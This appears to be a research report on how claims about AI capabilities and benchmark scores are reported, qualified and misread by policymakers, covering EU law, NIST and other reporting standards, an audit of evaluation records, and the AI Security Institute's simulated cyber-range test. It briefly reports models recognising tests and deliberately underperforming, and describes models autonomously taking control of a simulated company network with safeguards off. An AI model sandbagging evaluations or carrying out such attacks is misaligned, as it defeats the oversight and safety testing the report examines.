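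According to the letter's footnotes, the paper that the members considered debunked was "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", in which Microsoft researchers described an early version of GPT-4. To support this, the members cited Schaeffer and colleagues, who had shown that the choice of metric can make an ability seem to appear suddenly.

However, Schaeffer and colleagues neither re-analysed nor cited the Microsoft paper. The OpenAI models they tested were versions of GPT-3, and the claims they disputed came from four other papers, including the one by Wei and colleagues. The Microsoft paper mainly described what one model could do, so it had no curve across model sizes that could be redrawn with another metric. A better objection would have been that outsiders could not repeat the paper's tests, because OpenAI never released that version of GPT-4.

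The members also left out a disclaimer. Near the end of the version they cited, Schaeffer and colleagues emphasise that "nothing in this paper should be interpreted as claiming" that language models cannot display emergent abilities. They conclude that the earlier reports "might likely be a mirage", which is much weaker than "debunked". But their wording is stronger elsewhere. They write in the abstract that the alleged abilities "evaporate" under different metrics or better statistics, and they later call the choice of metric "likely wholly responsible" for them. A congressional aide might well read the abstract and miss the disclaimer eight pages later.

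CSET reads the letter as aimed at Wei and colleagues. That reading would make more sense, since Schaeffer and colleagues did dispute Wei and colleagues' findings, but it does not match the footnote. "Debunked" would still be too strong because, as Wei argues, metrics found after the jumps do not prove that anyone could have predicted the jumps.

Two months later, the research institute Data & Society cited the letter in a submission to NIST, *Response to RFI Related to NIST's Assignments Under the AI Executive Order* (2024), to support a statement that AI safety methods, and claims about AI technologies themselves, "lack scientific validity". Data & Society was arguing for better methods, and many tests of the time were weak. But readers of the submission would see a committee of Congress as the authority for a scientific judgement, and would have to follow two sets of footnotes to discover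 that one of the letter's examples was wrong.

### Where European law relies on capability

Mistakes about models' capabilities matter more now that laws depend on those capabilities. The European Union regulates AI systems by their risks but general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025). Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

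The strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". Under the current text of the law, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model is in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which evaluators assess with technical tools, including benchmarks. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The Commission may also place a model in this class by deciding, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent.

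That presumption uses computing as a stand-in for ability, but the relationship between the two changes every year. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that developers need two to six times less computing each year to reach the same performance. Over three years, that compounds to between 8 and 216 times less ($2^3$ and $6^3$). A developer in 2026 could therefore match a 2023 model that was right at the threshold while using far less computing. The threshold also leaves out the computing a model uses after training, when it reasons about an answer.

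*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold within months. Some of them may be well behind the leading models, since the largest training runs have probably exceeded $10^{26}$ operations. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the figure. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reported that in February the Commission made a review of the threshold a priority for the year but gave low priority to the criteria for systemic risk. The text in force at the end of July still had the original number.

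Benchmarks could correct some of these errors, but only if they measure the right thing. Recital 111, an explanatory passage of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls for benchmarks that are "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and systemic risk. Bengio and colleagues find that tests before release do not reliably predict either usefulness or risk in the real world, so researchers do not yet know how to build the benchmarks the recital calls for.

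The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* includes a proposal to combine results from a varied set of existing benchmarks using principal components analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that best capture the differences between models. A combined score depends less on the flaws of any one test. But on the Open LLM Leaderboard, model size drives much of what different benchmarks have in common, so the combined score could partly repeat what the computing threshold already measures. It would also provide little information about a specific danger, such as a model helping with a cyberattack.

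Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025) recommend running the most rigorous safety tests only on models that pass a capability threshold or that developers intend for high-risk uses. This saves money, but a model that scored low in the first round because of a poor prompt, or because it underperformed when it detected a test, might never undergo the tests that would have revealed the danger.

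A benchmark that works when lawmakers choose it may also stop working. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe this with a simple model:

$$s=q+\xi+\frac{\epsilon}{B}$$

Here $s$ is a system's score, $q$ its true quality, $\xi$ a systematic bias such as contamination, $\epsilon$ random error and $B$ the benchmark's validity. Validity falls as models master the easier questions or as answers leak. In this simplified model, halving $B$ doubles the random part of the error. In practice, scores near the maximum bunch together instead of scattering, but either way a fixed pass mark no longer separates the most capable models from the rest. Article 51 allows the Commission to add new benchmarks, but it will need a steady supply, and Esposito and Zhang argue that few experts can write hard enough questions.

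### Regulators, buyers and testing institutes

Other parts of the Act also involve benchmarks. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) list several in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 100 studies that criticise benchmarks. The researchers work at the Commission's Joint Research Centre but wrote in a personal capacity. They expect benchmarks to help show whether high-risk systems are accurate and secure, and to feature in the audits that EU and UK laws require of large online platforms. They consider people's trust in benchmarks disproportionate. Because they selected critical studies, their review shows what can go wrong but not how often.

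Critics sometimes overstate how far the EU AI Act relies on benchmarks. As adopted in 2024, Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but it only requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) overstates this by saying that the Act requires benchmarking of high-risk systems and that this determines whether a system may go on the market.

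Public bodies face a related problem when they buy AI. Branford and Kraft distinguish between evaluations that help someone choose a model and those that show whether it is ready for use. Suppose a tax office asks two chatbots the same 500 questions and they score 70% and 87%. The scores are good evidence about which one to shortlist, but they do not show whether the better one is safe for taxpayers to use, because the 13% of wrong answers might include advice that leads to fines.

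National testing bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute can run their own tests, often with access that other outsiders lack. Bengio and colleagues note that companies and governments partly rely on such evaluations for high-stakes decisions about releasing models. But these institutes still depend on their readers to include the test conditions when repeating a result, as the differing news reports on the UK institute's test of Claude Mythos Preview showed.

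### What the International AI Safety Report says about the evidence

More than 100 experts worked on the report by Bengio and colleagues, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. The report makes no policy recommendations. Its main warning about capability claims is that there is an "evaluation gap" between results before release and what happens afterwards.

Test results can mislead officials about both how useful and how dangerous a system is. Tests may overstate usefulness, as when an agent wrote working code that still needed considerable fixing before a real project could use it. They may also miss dangers, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and in experiments some have deliberately underperformed. Bengio and colleagues also describe a study in which models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to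 make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores were still similar to those of more reliable models.

Officials often cannot check the results themselves. Most developers do not track or disclose whether benchmark questions were in their training data. The report also warns that it is hard to prove with high confidence that a system cannot do something dangerous.

Even this careful report's summaries omit some conditions that its chapters include. The executive summary states that new capabilities "sometimes emerge unpredictably", but only a later chapter adds that researchers disagree about how unpredictable they are. In that chapter's example, models improved sharply at adding large numbers when people prompted them to work step by step. This shows the effect of better elicitation, whereas the dispute over emergence is mainly about what happens as models grow.

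A list of key developments near the front of one report says that agents can "reliably complete" some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. The half-hour figure appears to come from a study that used an 80% success rate, which a later chapter of the report describes as probably too low for unsupervised work in many professions. An official who read only the list could easily expect agents to succeed more often than that.

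Another passage soon made models look weaker than they were. The report, which covers evidence published before December 2025, says that the best systems succeed half the time on software tasks lasting just over two hours. It appeared in February 2026, the month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and even the low end of METR's estimate for that model was more than twice the report's figure. Any such report will be somewhat out of date because experts need time to review evidence, so officials should check the date before they repeat a limit.

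### Acting too early and waiting too long

Bengio and colleagues say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". Governments may lock in rules that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed to harm if they wait for conclusive evidence.

Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute told Gizmodo that hype could distract from pressing concerns such as AI's dependence on a handful of firms. Her concern is reasonable, although nobody in the article offers evidence that attention to one problem reduced action on another. Exaggerated claims can also lead to rules aimed at an ability that models lack.

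The opposite worry is that policymakers won't prepare for a danger they think has been debunked. CSET gives the example of models suddenly becoming able to find and exploit critical software vulnerabilities, which would be harder to handle than gradual progress. Epoch AI later found a jump in exploit writing in Claude Mythos Preview. This doesn't show that the ability emerged suddenly with model size, but someone who had dismissed the whole subject would be least prepared for that kind of surprise.

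Past forecasts give mixed evidence about how surprising future test results will be. CSET reports that participants in a 2021 forecasting competition greatly underestimated how well models would do on certain tests a year later. Their forecasts in 2022 for the following year were much more accurate.

Better evidence can take a long time to gather. CSET describes a RAND Corporation experiment in which teams planned biological attacks, some with a language model and some without. The model did not seem to help. But it took almost a year after GPT-4's release to design and run such trials, and a reassuring result about one model does not cover its successors. In their letter, the House members warned that developing good tests "could itself take years" and that NIST should not rush. That is sound advice for a scientific programme, but if governments postponed every safeguard until the tests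 were ready, several generations of models would come out first.

A simple calculation shows why a government may not need certainty. Let $p$ be the probability that a model has a dangerous ability, $C$ the cost of an unnecessary rule and $D$ the harm that the rule would prevent if the danger were real. The rule is worthwhile on average if

$$pD>(1-p)C \quad\Rightarrow\quad p>\frac{C}{C+D}$$

If the harm is 20 times the cost, the rule is worthwhile once the probability $p$ exceeds about 5%. If the rule would prevent only half the harm, the threshold rises to about 9%. Real costs are much harder to estimate, and a bad rule may last for years. Still, the decision depends on whether $p$ is closer to 1% or 20%, and descriptions like "taught itself" and "debunked" don't help anyone estimate it.

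### What nobody has shown

No available evidence shows that Murphy's post or the House letter changed a law. The House members asked NIST for a briefing, transparent grants and high scientific standards, and they would probably have asked for the same things without the sentence about emergent capabilities. The clearest documented effect is that Data & Society repeated the letter's general criticism. The text of the EU's AI Act shows that lawmakers relied on computing and benchmarks, but it doesn't show that an exaggerated score persuaded them to do so.

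No published survey or interview study appears to have asked officials what they take a benchmark score to mean, or whether they notice when a report leaves out the test conditions. The experiments on caveats and uncertainty mostly involved members of the public reading about health or economic statistics. Expert advisers may protect officials from some mistakes, but officials also work from short briefings condensed by someone else.

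Researchers could test whether unqualified results mislead policymakers by showing officials the same result with and without its conditions and asking which rule they would support. They could also compare successive drafts of a law with the claims that companies and campaigners made in public consultations. A claim that appears in a consultation response and then in the next draft would be better evidence of influence than a senator's post.

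## What do reporting standards ask for, and do reports comply?

An official can check the conditions behind a score only if the tester wrote them down. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, 2019) suggested that every released model come with a "model card", a page or two stating what the model was for, how its developers had tested it and how well it worked for different groups of people.

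Leading developers now publish a model card or "system card" with most major releases, and some run to more than a hundred pages. But McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, found little consistency in the details these reports give about tests for dangerous abilities. Companies also sometimes modify a published benchmark. For its o3 report, for example, OpenAI replaced the multiple-choice questions in ProtocolQA, a biology test, with open-ended ones. This made the test harder and more realistic, but a reader who misses the change will compare the score with results from an easier test.

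In a 2023 article in *Science*, *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, Burnell and colleagues argued that a single average hides where a system fails. They asked researchers to break scores down by type of problem and to publish the result for every test item. Item-level results also let readers compare two models question by question.

### What the current standards cover

NIST published a draft, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the draft is mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI systems. Its nine practices run from choosing an objective to publishing the results. The last three, on analysis and reporting, are to quantify uncertainty, share the details and data of the test, and "report qualified claims". Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, says that reporting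 qualified claims means not generalising a result beyond the benchmark's intended scope.

The draft also lists releasing transcripts, which record everything a model wrote and did during a test, as an emerging practice. In an example from Princeton University's response, transcripts from τ-bench, the customer-service test, showed that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation in every model. An accuracy score could not have shown this, because it counts a wrong refund the same as any other failure.

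The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) objects that NIST's advice on qualified claims assumes technical readers, although insurers and regulators also use the results. The criticism is reasonable because a confidence interval does not help readers who don't know what it is.

The comment period for the draft ended on 31 March. NIST does not appear to have published a final version, and other organisations were still linking to the draft in July. It has since started on other kinds of test. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), from late November, invites comments until 22 February on a draft about uplift studies, which measure how much a system improves what people can do. ("SI" apparently stands for "super intelligence".)

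The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a guide that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed in July 2026. The guide is for outside evaluators who use existing automated tests. It recommends that they define in advance the ability they want to measure, acknowledge what the test leaves out, and record each change they make while tuning the setup. The guide does not cover how to interpret results, so an evaluator could follow it and still claim that Model A "understands mathematics" because it got 96% of 500 sums right.

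ISED's guidance covers interpretation and applies to every kind of evaluator. Evaluators should disclose at least the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits and uncertainty of the results, and any conflicts of interest. Under the conflict-of-interest item, Epoch AI should have disclosed from the start that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath.

STREAM is more detailed. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it after consulting 23 experts, and it covers how developers report benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities. About 20 questions apply to a typical test. Some are basic, such as how many items the test had and which version of the model took it. Others are more demanding:

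- What result would have changed the developer's conclusion, and did the developer decide this beforehand?
- How long did staff have to interpret the results before release?
- Did anyone seriously disagree about what the results meant?

STREAM also requires developers to state which safeguards were active during the test. A model that refuses to answer gets a low score and appears harmless, but it may become dangerous once someone finds a way around the refusals.

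*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), another NIST draft, provides templates for describing datasets and models. NIST plans to submit the final version as a proposal for an international standard. The draft defines a model as only its design and parameters. It leaves out the surrounding software, which for an agent includes the scaffold, because NIST found too little established practice to build on.

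Two other projects have similar names. EvalCards, proposed by Dhar and colleagues in 2025, are forms that evaluators fill in to accompany their results. Reuel and colleagues built Evaluation Cards as a website that fills in what it can from published sources, because manual forms duplicate work and have rarely been popular.

| Document | Who it is for | What to report | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
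| NIST AI 800-2 (draft, January 2026) | Technical staff who run automated benchmarks | Uncertainty, test details and data, qualified claims | Other kinds of evaluation, such as trials with people |
| International network's guide (July 2026) | Outside evaluators who use existing tests | Purpose, ability measured, changes to the setup | Interpretation of results, most issues specific to agents |
| ISED's guidance | All evaluators | Purpose, method, model settings, limits, conflicts of interest | A fixed template |
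| STREAM (2025) | Developers who test for chemical and biological dangers | Answers to about 20 questions per test | Whether the test itself is any good |
| NIST AI 300-1 (draft, July 2026) | Organisations that document models or datasets | Facts listed in two templates | Scaffolds, filters and other surrounding software |
| Evaluation Cards (2026) | Readers of published results | Up to 28 facts per benchmark, mostly collected automatically | Decisions that testers never published |

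### What the law requires

All of these standards are voluntary. The legal duties are narrower, and the newest ones mostly concern severe risks.

In the European Union, developers of general-purpose models can follow a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk, including their test results and reasons for releasing the model. The Network's guide notes that the code also requires tests to be reproducible and to have internal and external validity. Signatories publish only summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive details.

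California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new model, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and fines for these large developers can reach $1 million per violation. The law does not require them to explain their models' coding or mathematics scores.

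American consumer law applies to a wider range of claims. Under the Federal Trade Commission's rules on advertising, a company needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. In 2025, the Commission brought a case against Workado, which advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the complaint, independent testing on general text found the tool only 53% accurate, and the underlying model had been trained to classify only academic writing. In a settlement that became final that August, Workado agreed not to make claims about the tool's accuracy without reliable evidence.

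The Workado case was about external validity, because the company sold a tool for use on all kinds of text when it was suited to one kind. But the rule requires a company to have evidence, not to publish it. It is less clear how the rule would apply to a developer that reports a correct benchmark score but leaves out the scaffold.

### The Evaluation Cards audit

Reuel and colleagues used their website to check how much information accompanies published results. Most of the data came from a shared database described in *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026). Contributors and conversion programs collect results from papers, leaderboards and test logs, and put them into one format. Each record can include who ran the test, the model tested, the settings and the scoring rule. Unknown settings stay blank instead of being filled in with an assumed default. The database also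 keeps conflicting results, such as the two MMLU scores for Meta's LLaMA 65B (63.7 and 48.8).

Reuel and colleagues audited a snapshot from 4 June 2026 with 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,955 results from 30 organisations. They grouped results that shared a model, a metric and the same part of a benchmark, which left 50,461 combinations. For each combination, they checked whether the records gave the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each token, and the maximum length of the answer. For agents, they also looked for the evaluation plan and its limits.

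The check failed 48,698 combinations (96.5%) because each lacked at least one required setting. The maximum length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%, while the plan and limits were missing from every agent result. The database had results from both the developer and someone else for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. On average, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, compared with 16.6% for the outsiders' records.

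These percentages describe the database, which may omit details that the original source included. One sample record lists the version of the test software HELM as "unknown", although HELM's developers publish their prompts and the models' answers. Evaluation Cards tells journalists that "an undisclosed detail is a claim deliberately not made". The audit can't support that, because a setting could be missing because a developer hid it, a developer forgot it, or a contributor did not copy it. A temperature could also be missing because some reasoning models do not let users set one.

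In another respect, the check was too lenient, because a record could pass without the prompt or the reasoning setting, both of which can change a score. Many of the 3.5% that passed may therefore still be impossible to reproduce.

### How well the benchmarks are documented

Reuel and colleagues also measured how much the database says about each benchmark, using 28 fields that include its purpose, scoring and known limitations. They calculated

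$$\text{completeness}=\frac{1}{28}\sum_{f=1}^{28}s_f$$

where $s_f$ is 1 if field $f$ is filled in, 0 if it is blank and a fraction if only some of its parts are filled in. The median was 10.7%, equivalent to three fields out of 28.

The median score is low mostly for a technical reason. Many of the fields come from automatically generated summaries of each benchmark's documentation, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. Among the benchmarks used to test GPT-5, those with a summary scored 93% and the rest scored 11%. A benchmark with an excellent 50-page paper could score 11% because nobody had generated its summary yet.

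### How often results have a second source

The audit had 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark, ignoring differences in metrics and parts of benchmarks. For 98.2% of these pairs, only one party had reported a result. Developer-only results were most common on tests of agents (15.1%) and general tests (12.5%), but rare on safety tests (0.8%). The high rate for agents is a concern because their scores depend heavily on the scaffold the developer chose.

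The 98.2% figure is probably too high, because the database is missing some outside results. Reuel and colleagues list FrontierMath as a benchmark on which only the developer had reported a score for GPT-5, but Epoch AI published one in 2025. The figure also gives thousands of little-known models the same weight as famous ones. GPT-5 had results from 19 organisations, and 87% of those results came from outsiders. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, 41.4% of models had results from at least two organisations.

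When several parties reported a score, Reuel and colleagues checked whether

$$\frac{\text{highest score}-\text{lowest score}}{\text{range of the metric}}>0.05$$

On a scale from 0 to 100, this means a difference of more than five points. Of 181 groups of comparable scores from different organisations, 94 exceeded the threshold, which gives the 51.9% in the audit's headline findings. This does not mean that half of all published scores conflict, because the 94 groups are less than 0.2% of the 50,461 combinations. Only 7.2% of the model-benchmark pairs with several reporters had a difference above the threshold.

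The paper is also unclear about who counts as a separate party. Its text refers to different organisations, but its formula groups reporters by their relationship to the developer, so two independent laboratories would count as one.

The threshold doesn't account for chance. On a 30-problem math competition, two extra correct answers raise a score by 6.7 points, enough for the audit to flag the difference. On a test with 10,000 questions, a four-point difference would be much stronger evidence that something in the setup had changed, but the audit would not flag it.

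Some of the differences may come from errors in matching names. The website has to match "gpt-4" with "OpenAI GPT-4", and different spellings of the same benchmark with each other. Reuel and colleagues checked samples of 200 names by hand and found that the software was right for 98.3% of models, 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks. Merging two benchmarks makes their different scores look like a disagreement, while splitting one benchmark into two hides the fact that two parties tested the same thing.

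The audit's most striking example may involve a similar mistake. On MMLU-Pro, Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2, while Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. But Llama 3.2 is a family of models with between 1 billion and 90 billion parameters, and the audit doesn't specify which sizes the two organisations tested. A difference in model size could easily explain the 41-point gap.

The Evaluation Cards website now shows better figures. Of the 134,652 combinations it covers, 78% are missing at least one setup item, and differences between parties exceed the threshold in 21% of the groups it can compare. These figures don't establish that reporting has improved since June, because the collection is more than two and a half times as large and the website describes the setup items differently from the paper. Someone would have to apply the June rules to new results to find out whether testers are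 disclosing more.

Despite these problems, the audit is good evidence that a score and its basic settings seldom appear in the same place. Bean and colleagues found a similar gap in their review of benchmark papers, few of which used statistical tests or estimated uncertainty. Neither study shows how often a determined reader could find the missing information elsewhere.

### What evaluators may keep secret

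ISED advises against publishing datasets with dangerous content, such as instructions for making weapons, and methods for getting around a model's safeguards. It also advises evaluators to hold back a large share of their test questions, because developers could use published ones to generate similar practice questions.

ISED would give different readers different amounts of detail. The public might get a description of how the evaluators built and checked the dataset, perhaps with invented examples. Governments and other trusted bodies could see more, and developers may need a full account of any weakness to fix it. For chemical and biological tests, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers show the omitted details to an independent body, such as a government testing institute, and include that body's statement in the report. SB 53 also lets companies remove information to protect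 trade secrets or public safety, but they must say what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the original for five years.

These are good reasons to withhold test questions and some prompts, but they do not explain most of the gaps in the audit. The maximum answer length, the number of questions, the number of attempts and the confidence interval are useless to someone who wants to build a weapon. Commercial secrecy is a more plausible reason for leaving out details of a scaffold, which may have taken a company months to develop. The company can still say that it used a private scaffold and give the model's score with a public one.

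### Burden, box-ticking and gaming

For their framework, Reuel and colleagues reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice and extracted 730 separate recommendations, more than anyone could follow. Amironesei and Dunietz acknowledge that documentation takes time and money and can delay a release, but add that it can save time later because staff can find information that would otherwise be scattered across teams.

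Some items take more work or money to report than others. Recording the settings takes little work, since test programs usually log them, and Batzner and colleagues provide software that converts the logs of three widely used programs. It is also easy to follow Evaluation Cards' advice to use a benchmark's standard version and state the units, but recruiting experts for a human comparison can be very expensive. ISED suggests that disclosure should be proportional to a system's risk and likely impact, so a student testing a small model would not need to disclose as much as a company releasing a powerful one.

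A common standard could even reduce the work of reporting. McCaslin and colleagues point out that developers write their reports under severe time pressure, often with contributions from several teams. A template saves these teams from deciding each time what to include.

A complete form can still describe a bad test, such as one whose answers were in the model's training data. Reuel and colleagues worry that companies will present a high completeness score as proof of a rigorous evaluation, so their website gives no grades or pass marks. STREAM, by contrast, includes a rubric for scoring reports. The rubric makes it easier to compare companies and put pressure on those with the worst reporting, but it also gives companies a number to aim for. McCaslin and colleagues state that the rubric assesses the reporting, not the test.

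ISED warns that very rigid rules can encourage gaming. For example, if a template requires the settings of the published run but not the number of runs, a developer can test many versions, publish the best result and still fill in every box truthfully. The Network's advice to document every change to the setup would help, as would publishing a plan before the test. Evaluation Cards has a field for a link to such a plan, but in June it was blank for every benchmark. The field is new, so few testers can have known about it, but when it is blank, readers can't tell how many other results the developer discarded.

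## How should a researcher write the claim?

The sentence that people remember and repeat has room for about five of the 28 facts about a benchmark that Evaluation Cards can include, so a researcher has to decide which ones readers need most.

### Which facts go where

For each fact about a test, the researcher can ask whether changing it would change a reader's conclusion. Suppose a company reports that Model A got 96% of 500 sums right. Readers who learned that the model had used a calculator would no longer conclude that it can add by itself, so the sentence has to mention the calculator. Their conclusion would stay the same if they learned that the test had 520 sums instead of 500, so the exact number can go in a table.

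How a researcher should write the claim depends partly on what the claim is about. For example, a firm that will buy Model A together with a calculator cares mainly about how well the two work together. It also depends on what readers will assume by default. Most people assume that a model had one try at each question and that the tested version is the one they can buy. A researcher most needs to mention a condition when the usual assumption is wrong, as it was for the preview version of o3.

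Researchers who aren't sure whether a condition matters can change it and run the test again. Changing the reasoning setting moved GPT-5's score on one set of sums by almost 22 points, so any claim about that score should state the setting. If rewording the prompt moves a score by only half a point, the wording can go in an appendix.

| Place | What to put there | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The claim itself | Model version, task, metric, the condition that most affects the result, uncertainty | Many people will see only this sentence |
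| Abstract or announcement | Baseline, who ran the test and who paid for it, main limit | Readers need these to judge how impressive and trustworthy the result is |
| Table or appendix | Prompts, temperature, answer limits, grading rules, number of runs, discarded settings, results for each item | Other researchers need these to repeat or compare the test |

A baseline is a score to compare the result with, such as the score of a person, an older model or random guessing. ISED also recommends showing how a result compares with other models' scores, because when every model does very well on a benchmark, the scores no longer distinguish the models. For example, a score of 97% means little if ten older models got 96%.

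A fact can move up the table when it matters more than usual. The date a test's questions were written usually belongs in the appendix. But ISED gives the example of asking who the prime minister of Canada is, a question whose right answer changes over time. If a fifth of a test's questions were like that, a model with current information could lose points for correct answers because the answer key is old, and the announcement should give the date.

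Putting five facts in one sentence can make it clumsy. A more exact noun or verb often makes a qualifier unnecessary. For example, "adds 20-digit numbers" is more precise than "can do arithmetic" and hardly longer. A headline has even less room, so the writer should narrow its claim until it is true without the conditions left out.

### Three claims rewritten

All the models and numbers in these examples are invented.

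**"Model A suddenly learned to add at 20 billion parameters."** The developer tested three sizes of the model and saw a jump under exact match. A better version gives a second metric, calculated from the same answers:

> Three versions of Model A attempted 1,000 sums with eight-digit answers, without a calculator. The 2-billion-parameter version got 2% exactly right, the 6-billion version got 17%, and the 20-billion version got 66% (95% interval 63% to 69%). The share of correct digits rose more evenly, from 60% to 80% and then 95%.

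The developer would add that it ran the test itself, that it trained only one model at each size, and that guessing would get about 10% of the digits right. It would also drop "suddenly". If the two smaller models had done no better than guessing and the largest had got 95% of the digits right, the developer could have written that accuracy rose sharply under both metrics between 6 and 20 billion parameters. Even then, it would need more training runs to rule out luck.

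**"Model B beats Model C."** Here the developer of Model B has tested both models on the same questions, with the same prompts and grader.

> At their highest reasoning settings, Model B 2.1 correctly answered 78.0% of 1,000 questions about small-business tax and Model C 4 correctly answered 74.5%, a lead of 3.5 points (95% interval 0.8 to 6.2).

The interval comes from a question-by-question comparison, in which Model B alone was right on 110 questions and Model C alone on 75. The sentence includes the reasoning setting because the result depends on it. At the default settings, Model C was ahead by 1.0 point, with an interval from −1.7 to 3.7, so the test did not show which model was better for someone who never changes the settings. The announcement should include that result and disclose that Model B's developer ran the test and that Model B cost three times as much per question. A suitable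 headline would be "Model B leads Model C on tax questions at top settings".

**"Language models cannot reconcile a company's accounts."** The researchers behind this claim gave three models 50 sets of accounts and saw no successes.

> In November 2026, Models D, E and F each had four two-hour tries at reconciling 50 sets of small-company accounts with a spreadsheet tool. No model fully reconciled any set. This is compatible with each model succeeding on up to about 6% of such accounts.

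The 6% comes from the 3/n rule, where n is the 50 sets of accounts, not the 200 tries. Replacing "cannot" with "none of them did" and adding a date keeps the claim true when a better model appears.

The announcement would say that two bookkeepers had reconciled 47 of the 50 sets, which shows that most of the sets were solvable, and that the researchers had tried three prompts and two scaffolds. It should also say why the models failed. If the models ran out of time in most attempts, extending the two-hour limit would be the change most likely to affect the result, so the researchers should rerun the test with a longer limit before making any broader claim.

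*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that neither GPT-6 Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved any "Elite" challenge on FrontierCyber, the company's test on real software and hardware. This claim names the models and the test, so readers are unlikely to mistake it for a limit on AI in general. Readers also need the number of Elite challenges to work out how high a success rate would still be consistent with solving none.

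The name of a difficulty level can't replace a description of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra solved 30% of the challenges that Irregular calls "Medium" and 39% of those it calls "Hard". Someone who read only that the model solved 39% of hard challenges would expect it to do better on the medium ones.

### A report with three large conditions

On 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced that two OpenAI models had taken control of Zero Energy, a simulated company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the network as the institute's hardest "cyber range", its term for a simulation in which a model must plan and carry out a whole attack. AISI had used many standard defences and, unlike in its earlier range, had not planted a way in. The models had a goal but no human help.

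GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and an unrelated technical fault ended a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, though AISI noted that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

Three conditions limit what people can conclude from this.

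| Condition | What the result does not show | What it still shows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off | That a member of the public could get the released model to do this | What the model could do if someone removed or got around the safeguards |
| No security team was watching | That the model could avoid detection or keep its access | That it could get past the network's automated defences |
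| A setup error gave the models extra access at the start | That they could have broken in from outside | That they could take control from a position like that of an attacker who is already partly inside |

How much the safeguards matter depends on the reader. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, and OpenAI told The Guardian that it then launched the model with tighter safeguards. A company worried about ordinary ChatGPT users should therefore be careful about applying the result to them. A government planning for next year has less reason to discount it. Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI五小时攻破最难“黑客考题”*, a Chinese news report, that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects openly downloadable models to have similar abilities in 2027, and that people may be able to remove their safeguards. AISI mentions the safeguards in its introduction, right after the success rates, where both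 kinds of reader need them.

The lack of defenders matters most to anyone asking whether real companies are in danger. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours. A security team would have had many hours to notice such a run, but nobody has tested whether one would.

The setup error changed where the attack started. The models still had no login details, but they could reach internal systems that AISI had meant to be harder to reach. It is therefore accurate to write that they "took control of the network", but "broke into the network" is too strong. The error probably does not explain why the Astra models did better than Sol, since Sol apparently had the same advantage and still failed. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range.

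Other conditions have a less obvious effect. The simulated network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search through. A fact like this can go in the body of the report, because it would leave a reader unsure whether to be more or less worried.

Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%, since $0.78^{12}\approx0.05$. More importantly, all 12 runs used the same network. They are good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably beat Zero Energy under these conditions, but they don't show what share of other hardened networks it could beat.

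All three conditions fit into one sentence: "With its safeguards off, no defenders active and a head start from a setup error, GPT-6.2 Astra took control of a hardened simulated company network in all 12 runs." The abstract on AISI's page for the technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), mentions the safeguards but omits the other two conditions and whether the models succeeded.

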